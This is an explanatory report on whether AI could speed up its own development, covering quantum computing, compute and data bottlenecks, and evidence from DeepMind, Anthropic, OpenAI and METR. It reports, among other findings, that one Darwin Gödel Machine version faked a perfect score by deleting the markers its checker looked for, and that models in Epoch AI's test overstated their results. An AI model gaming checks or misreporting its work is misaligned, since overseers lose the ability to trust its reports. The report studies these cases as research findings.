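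Researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum computing company QuEra achieved larger savings by having language models redesign circuits for eight tasks. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports that the combined use of qubits and running time fell by factors of between four and more than 9,100. One task had needed about 190,000 qubits and now needs fewer than 2,400. Most of the savings came from new ways of organising the calculation, which suggests that the models did more than tidy up human designs.

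These improvements matter because the break-even time is proportional to the square of the quantum query time. If AI cut the query time by a factor of 4.7, as in the factoring example, the break-even time against a million processors would fall from 32 years to about a year and a half. But this would be a one-time gain, because a circuit has only so many unnecessary gates to remove.

Finding new uses for quantum computers is harder to automate because there is no quick test of success. *QuantumMind* (Zuo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a classical problem and proposes a quantum algorithm that might speed it up. Fixed rules then check the proposal for common mistakes, such as ignoring the time it takes to load the data. The system scored 48% higher than the best alternative on 582 problems. However, a proposal that passes the checks may still be wrong, and Zuo and colleagues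 call the work hypothesis generation, not algorithm discovery.

### Could quantum simulation improve chips?

For the two technologies to form a loop, quantum computers must also speed up AI. The most plausible indirect way is by simulating new materials. Sevilla's 2019 research report, *Quantum Computing*, suggests that such simulations could help design better AI chips. Sevilla also asks whether they could improve quantum hardware, which could then run better simulations.

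Neither question has a clear answer yet. IonQ, which makes ion-trap quantum computers, estimates that simulating a standard model of magnetism with 100 interacting particles would take about 10,000 physical qubits and about a month, according to Lupa.cz's *Vývoj kvantových počítačů jde nad očekávání rychle, další kvantová výhoda, nová architektura*. Older designs needed far more qubits, but a model magnet is much simpler than a new transistor material.

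Sevilla also points out that the large known speedups are for simulating how a system changes over time. The known speedups are smaller for finding a system's most stable state, which designers often want to know. Classical approximations are good enough for many engineering purposes, so a quantum computer would help most with materials whose electrons interact too strongly for those approximations to work.

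### How long would one trip round the loop take?

The generation time limits how quickly a loop between AI and quantum computing can accelerate, and that time depends on what the AI improves. No one has measured it for such a loop, so the following ranges are rough estimates based on the examples above and the companies' published plans.

| What the AI improves | Steps before the next improvement can build on it | Rough generation time |
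|---|---|---|
| Circuits, codes and decoders | Search, check, install on an existing machine | Days to months |
| The quantum computer | Design, fabricate, assemble, cool, calibrate | One to three years |
| Materials for classical chips | Simulate, make samples, test, design a chip, manufacture it | Several years |

The software route can be very fast. Majdoddin's work on 3-SAT took days, and the Helios team cut its record error rate tenfold within a month by changing error-correcting codes on the same machine. But part of that gain came from using more physical qubits per logical qubit, 37 instead of 10.

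IBM introduced an improved version of its Nighthawk processor in September 2026, plans to connect two processors of the next version in 2027, and expects to have its Starling computer in 2029 (IBM, 2026). AI could shorten the design work between these machines, but engineers would still have to make the chips, wire them together and cool them. Improving the hardware is the slowest route because it requires laboratory work on top of the one or two years that an ordinary chip design cycle takes.

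Only the software route is fast enough to fit into a takeoff that lasts months, and it mostly improves quantum computers without improving AI. The two slower routes might improve AI, but a takeoff on ordinary hardware could end before the first new chip arrived.

### A compute overhang without new ideas

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argued that AI researchers can treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator" that would run some known calculations faster but would not change how people think about AI. They based this on the record so far, in which quantum algorithms had efficiently solved problems that were already precisely defined but had not helped anyone define a new one. They therefore expected quantum computing to produce something like a compute overhang, in which extra computing power suddenly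 makes old, inefficient methods practical. They called their article exploratory and said they might have overlooked something important.

The claim that quantum computing brings no new kind of AI has held up fairly well. The proposals for quantum machine learning discussed above mostly perform familiar tasks with fewer steps or less memory. The best counterexample is Tang's recommendation algorithm, a new classical method derived from a quantum one. Sevilla and Moreno acknowledge that quantum computing has inspired new algorithms in rare cases, but such algorithms could help AI even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

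Their expectation of an overhang now looks too strong for AI. An overhang requires existing AI software to run much faster as soon as the hardware is ready, and nobody has found a quantum algorithm that speeds up large models this way. Hardware would have to keep improving for years after the first useful machines appeared before a quadratic speedup gave an advantage, so companies would see it coming. A sufficiently large machine could, however, do factoring and some simulations as soon as it was built.

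AI has also made a sudden jump from better algorithms more likely. In 2019 the obvious way to get a sudden jump was to build a better quantum computer, but the recent circuit designs reduced the computing resources required for some calculations several-fold without new hardware. If an AI found a much better quantum algorithm for training, machines that companies had built for chemistry could become useful for AI within weeks. Those machines would still be few and slow, so the new algorithm would need to provide far more than a quadratic speedup.

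## What slows progress when AI does the research?

Once AI can do AI research, a laboratory can get more researchers by running more copies. The scarce resources are then chips for experiments and training runs, data to learn from, reliable ways to tell a better model from a worse one, and good judgement about what to try. Researchers disagree about whether these shortages would only slow a self-improvement loop or would stop it from accelerating, and the best data so far support both answers.

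In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's chips could generate in a day, about 10¹³, by the number that AI models generated in one set of tests on research tasks of up to a working day, about 500,000. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use none of its chips to serve customers.

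### A million researchers and a fixed number of chips

Suppose a laboratory replaces its 1,000 researchers with a million equally good AI researchers but gets no more chips for experiments. Research speeds up enormously if careful thought can replace most experiments, but if every idea needs a large experiment, nearly all the AI researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. If *σ* is 0, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road. A common formula for total research effort is

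*F = (½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)^(1/s)*, where *s = (σ − 1)/σ*.

Here *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is the number of researchers, both measured relative to their starting levels. The equal weights are only for illustration. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *F* = √(*KL*). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if *K* stays at 1.

| *σ* | 1 million researchers | 1 billion researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
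|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

A fixed number of chips caps research effort if *σ* is below 1 (the inputs are complements), but not if it is above 1 (they are substitutes). But a value just below 1 still allows a very large speed-up, so a shortage of chips could rule out endless acceleration without ruling out a rapid takeoff.

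### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 annual observations of staff numbers, wages, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers.

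When computing became much cheaper relative to staff, the laboratories used far more of it per employee. One analysis that treats computing power as the input therefore gives an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 2.58, which implies that computing and researchers are good substitutes.

The other analysis counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a laboratory has ten times as much computing power but its largest model takes ten times as much computing power to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This analysis gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers would not help without more large experiments.

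The difference matters for an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed number of chips. If the inputs are substitutes, the loop accelerates when extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research, as in the Jones-based equation. If they are complements, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

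Neither estimate is reliable. Companies publish little about their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same every year, so the data cannot show how laboratories respond when it changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but there is no public evidence that it did.

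The estimate of 2.58 also depends on the method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line, unlike the other two estimates.

Progress depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They add that AIs doing research could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. If an experiment that uses a thousandth of the computing power is just as informative, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many. That gain comes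 only once, so to keep accelerating with a fixed set of chips, the AI would have to keep finding ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.

### Do ideas get harder faster than AI labour grows?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth at a rising rate seldom lasts, so anyone who predicts it for AI needs unusually strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and any research step that doesn't speed up can hold back the rest. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained growth towards a singularity a strong assumption. They write that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

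There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues note that agriculture and drug development have also needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

But research can get much harder while its returns stay well above 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in those four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of researchers came with about five doublings of transistors. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much labour, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. This comparison overstates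 the returns to labour, because chip makers were also buying more and better equipment.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of the returns to research in fields related to AI. Most come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
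| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for algorithms in general is especially rough, and the one for image recognition could plausibly range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson estimate that the returns for AI software are between 1 and 4.

They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips. In the years the data cover, computing power grew quickly, which let researchers run more experiments and pick the easy improvements at each new scale. The lower range includes 1, so it does not show whether progress would accelerate.

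Progress could still be fast at first if returns were below 1. Suppose full automation cuts the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient within ten months. The next five doublings would take another three and a half years. If superintelligence needed only a 30-fold gain, the takeoff would be rapid even though the growth rate was falling.

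Chan and colleagues use newer estimates for three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1. Using the averages, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if nothing else slowed it.

The average for *λ*, which measures how much extra researchers help, looks suspiciously high at 1.4. It implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, but they should make less than twice as much because they sometimes duplicate each other's work. The figure may therefore include some of the benefit of growing computing power, a problem that Chan and colleagues recognise in such estimates generally. If *λ* were 0.8 and the returns to research stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 28 months.

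### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these quantities into one condition. With a fixed supply of people and chips, AI progress accelerates by itself if

*r × e × 6.5 > 1*.

Here *r* is the returns to research, and *e* is the proportion by which one extra point of AI capability raises research effort. The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The 6.5 is the number of points gained each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

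Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model that Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true gain per point was probably smaller, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

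The result is sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But *r* could also be lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were now growing ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold about 31%.

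### Training compute and data

A better algorithm may also be of little use without a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula,

*C = min(A, T) × T*,

in which capability *C* depends on training compute *T* and the quality of the algorithms *A*, and better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

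Real algorithms are unlikely to reach such a sharp limit. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size, though nobody knows how many exist.

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current pace of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, AI systems already get around this by attempting problems and learning from whether their answers pass a check, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.

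Skills that can't be checked quickly could therefore lag behind, as Ord also argues. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities that a computer can test, such as optimising training code, than across a broad range of abilities.

### Telling a better AI from a worse one

A self-improvement loop needs a way to decide which changes to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that this evaluation was the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement it examined. It ranks evaluation methods by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and an AI's judgement of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have generally demonstrated stronger improvement with the more reliable methods.

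The weakest methods can go wrong without anybody noticing. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions were better in fluency and style but not much more faithful to the original. Other work has found that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. Over many rounds, such a system could keep rewarding itself for changes that only look like improvements.

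Better evaluation often needs more computing power. A program can check within minutes whether new training code runs faster and gives the same results. But a laboratory may have to train one of the largest models to find out whether a new training method still helps at that scale. Reliable evaluation is therefore scarce partly because laboratories don't have enough chips for experiments.

Choosing what to work on is harder still to automate. Chen and colleagues divide this into predicting which ideas will succeed and deciding which questions deserve attention. Later experiments can check the predictions, but there is no obvious test for the choice of questions. As Ord cautioned, more copies of the same AI may not help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under standard models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research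 than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and models capability, the share of research tasks an AI can do, separately from efficiency, the amount it gets done per unit of computing power.

The same argument can also support an explosion. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, an AI that becomes excellent adds more than the number of copies suggests. AI may also become able to do the tasks it cannot yet do. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

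### When the test takes place outside the computer

Physical experiments limit even an AI with perfect judgement, because choosing better experiments does not make them run faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models this with simulated researchers that test one hypothesis at a time. Each picks the best available hypothesis with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, a researcher with a *b* of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and one with a *b* of 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the better researcher is less than five times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses become, it is at most nine times as fast, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

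In the simulations, a researcher that always chose correctly took about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulations leave out Loosemore and Goertzel's suggestion that a more intelligent researcher might find a quicker test.

In AI development, chip manufacture is the clearest case of such a limit, and building a new factory takes years.

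### Which shortages would more chips relieve?

More ordinary chips would let a laboratory run more AI researchers, more experiments and larger training runs. The added chips would help less if the laboratory's largest models grew just as quickly. In Whitfill and Wu's second analysis, doubling the computing power for both research and training leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. To benefit fully, the laboratory would have to use more of the new chips for experiments and fewer for scaling up its largest model.

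AI could also help to supply the chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops take longer, so chip production may be the least likely to produce a takeoff within months, even though it is the most likely to keep accelerating. Opposition from residents can slow progress further. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

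The table compares what more ordinary chips would do with what a large, error-corrected quantum computer might do, given the algorithms known today.

| Shortage | More ordinary chips | A large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI models | Large help, unless the biggest models grow as fast | No known help with large models |
| Training runs | Direct help | No known method that is faster in practice |
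| Data | Help where a computer can check the answers | Possibly new data from simulated chemistry and physics |
| Evaluation | Help where the test is a calculation | Possibly checks on proposed molecules and materials |
| Judgement about what to study | No direct help | No known help |
| Chip manufacture | Help with design, little with production | Possibly better materials, after years of testing |

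Quantum computers might therefore relieve shortages in chemistry and materials science, but the most disputed shortage is computing power for experiments on AI models. Those experiments consist mostly of the same calculations as ordinary training, so a laboratory short of computing power would do far better to buy graphics chips than quantum computers.

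## What has AI-assisted AI research achieved so far?

AI has sped up AI research, but the size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Agents working alone have found many small improvements that a program can check, but have done much worse on tasks that needed a new idea. Inside AI companies, where people and AI work together, estimates range from no significant speed-up to double the pace.

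### Loops with an automatic score

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one of the first loops to improve a leading AI company's own training. A user gives the system a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the next round.

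AlphaEvolve improved the code that divides up large matrix multiplications when Google trains Gemini. This made those calculations 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

Amdahl's law explains why making these calculations 23% faster shortened training by only 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the time a step takes, so the calculations must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had cut their time to zero, training would still have taken about 95% as long.

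This is a feedback loop because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, whose training it helps speed up. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle takes months. If each cycle took three months and cut training time by 1%, halving the training time would take about 17 years.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It consists of a language model and a scaffold of tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, shows it a task it failed and prompts it to change its scaffold. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, the system adds it to an archive of versions that later rounds can start from.

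After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14% to 31%. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to try several solutions and choose between them. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

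That brought it roughly level with the best hand-designed open-source agents. Its language model stayed the same, so the result fits Ord's expectation that a loop that changes only the scaffold soon runs out of improvements. Such a loop can also go wrong. When the researchers asked it to stop the model from pretending to have used its tools, one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the checking program looked for.

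Even an honest score on SWE-bench overstates how useful an agent is. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics chip, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Over about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. When Karpathy applied all the changes it kept to a larger model, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

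Most of the changes were small adjustments, such as new values for constants in the rule that updates the weights. In one case, the agent changed the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A new seed can improve a score by luck without making the method any better. Karpathy considered the adjustments real but not yet ground-breaking research, and found the agents too cautious with open-ended ideas. The process also wasn't recursive self-improvement, because the changes improved a small model and not the commercial model used as the agent.

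Autoresearch may have stopped at 11% because few improvements were left, or because the agent could not find the larger ones. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, suggests that large improvements can remain after many small ones. According to 4o4-ai's summary of METR's analysis, the third record introduced a breakthrough optimiser called Muon, but another deep idea did not appear until the 58th. 4o4-ai also warns that agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data, that the list of records leaves out every failed attempt, and that a model with 124 million weights trained on eight chips may not behave like one of the largest models.

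### When the task needs a new idea

Epoch AI ran a more direct test of originality in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A laboratory that relied on such reports to choose its next experiments could waste a lot of computing power.

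Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better research. A test of this kind stops being valid once its answer enters the training data, which makes it hard to use for comparing successive generations of models.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) criticizes most tests of AI agents' research ability for using narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tried something closer to ordinary research, giving agents two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

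Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and a researcher who has already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, Kirgis and colleagues' result is similar to Epoch AI's. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but failed at deciding what to try or what the results meant.

Anthropic has reported a better result on a problem in AI safety. According to Business Standard, the company had AI agents investigate whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to a full solution in more than 800 hours of combined work. The agents had much more working time, and people had chosen the problem. The agents could also score their progress by measuring how much of the stronger model's ability survived the weak supervision, which makes the task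 more like Karpathy's loop than like the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

### More code at Anthropic

The companies use AI mainly to help their own staff, so tests of agents working alone miss much of the effect. According to Anthropic figures that Business Standard reported in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the company's production systems by May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical estimate was a fourfold gain in productivity, though the company said that these figures probably overstate the true gain.

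Suppose that in 2024 a researcher spent half of each day coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every project needs a fixed amount of each, even instant coding would only double the number of projects the researcher finishes and the amount of code they produce. If their code output rose eightfold, they must therefore be writing more code per project. Either faster coding has made new kinds of work worthwhile, or some of the extra code adds little.

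If extra code can partly make up for a lack of the other work, the gain may be larger. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, a common assumption in economics, eight times as much code would multiply this researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. For a researcher who originally spent a fifth of the day on coding, the factor would be about 1.5.

Kwa makes an argument of this kind in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* and concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. One reader of the post replied that they test more product ideas than before and find good ones about as often.

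People can also save time without producing much of value. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed of work and its value. If AI takes an hour to draw twenty charts that would have taken a week by hand, the gain in speed looks enormous. But if nobody would have made more than two of those charts without AI, the gain in value is much smaller.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

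For a whole laboratory, it is more useful to measure how fast its models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment draws on about 15 interviews and Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models.

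The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives results from several analyses of it, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds Anthropic's own earlier estimate.

| Data or method | Speed of progress since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
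| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's estimate without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 |

METR gives two possible reasons the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

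Infobae reports further reasons for caution. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speedup measured against that period. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving fastest at those tasks.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. If the pace of progress really has doubled and METR's guess is right, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

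Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

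*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, reached a different finding from the published one and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. All these figures are close to 2, so the dispute is more about how openly Anthropic described the speed-up than about how large it was.

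METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

### Google's steady index

Google DeepMind found no comparable effect in its own data. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index rose steadily, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

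The result is valuable because Google had adopted AI coding very widely. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that the AI-generated share of new code had tripled since 2024. If the amount of AI-written code determined the pace of progress, that increase should have been visible in the index.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different account. In an interview covered in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up the development of recent Gemini models, but insisted that people must continue to oversee the process.

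Kavukcuoglu may have had newer evidence, since Google released two of its four latest models after the October report or just before it. AI could also have contributed to the research for some time before the index showed any effect. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the contribution and was speaking as the head of a company promoting its new models. The October measurement is better evidence about the period it covers, and no similar measurement exists yet for November.

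Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than in well-known forecasts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail, so the argument does not directly contradict METR's estimate.

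### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

If the loss is in the usual units, a loss of *L* means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of *e*⁻ᴸ. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

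Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing power and only a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) expands on this explanation, suggesting that OpenAI had struggled for about two years to train larger base models and that, when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect within a few months.

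According to that explanation, much of the acceleration is a one-off catch-up that needed little help from AI. The slow earlier trend supports this, because it makes the later trend look steep by comparison. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

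OpenAI's models improved during those three years, but most of the gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives figures for four OpenAI models.

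| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but the second-lowest score.

The measures also disagreed in the opposite direction in 2026, when pretraining loss broke from its trend but two broader capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December that tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output. A reasoning model can write pages of working before it answers, and a benchmark measures the final answer. Pretraining loss measures a single prediction without any working.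 A model could therefore become much better at single predictions while gaining less than its predecessors from a long chain of reasoning.

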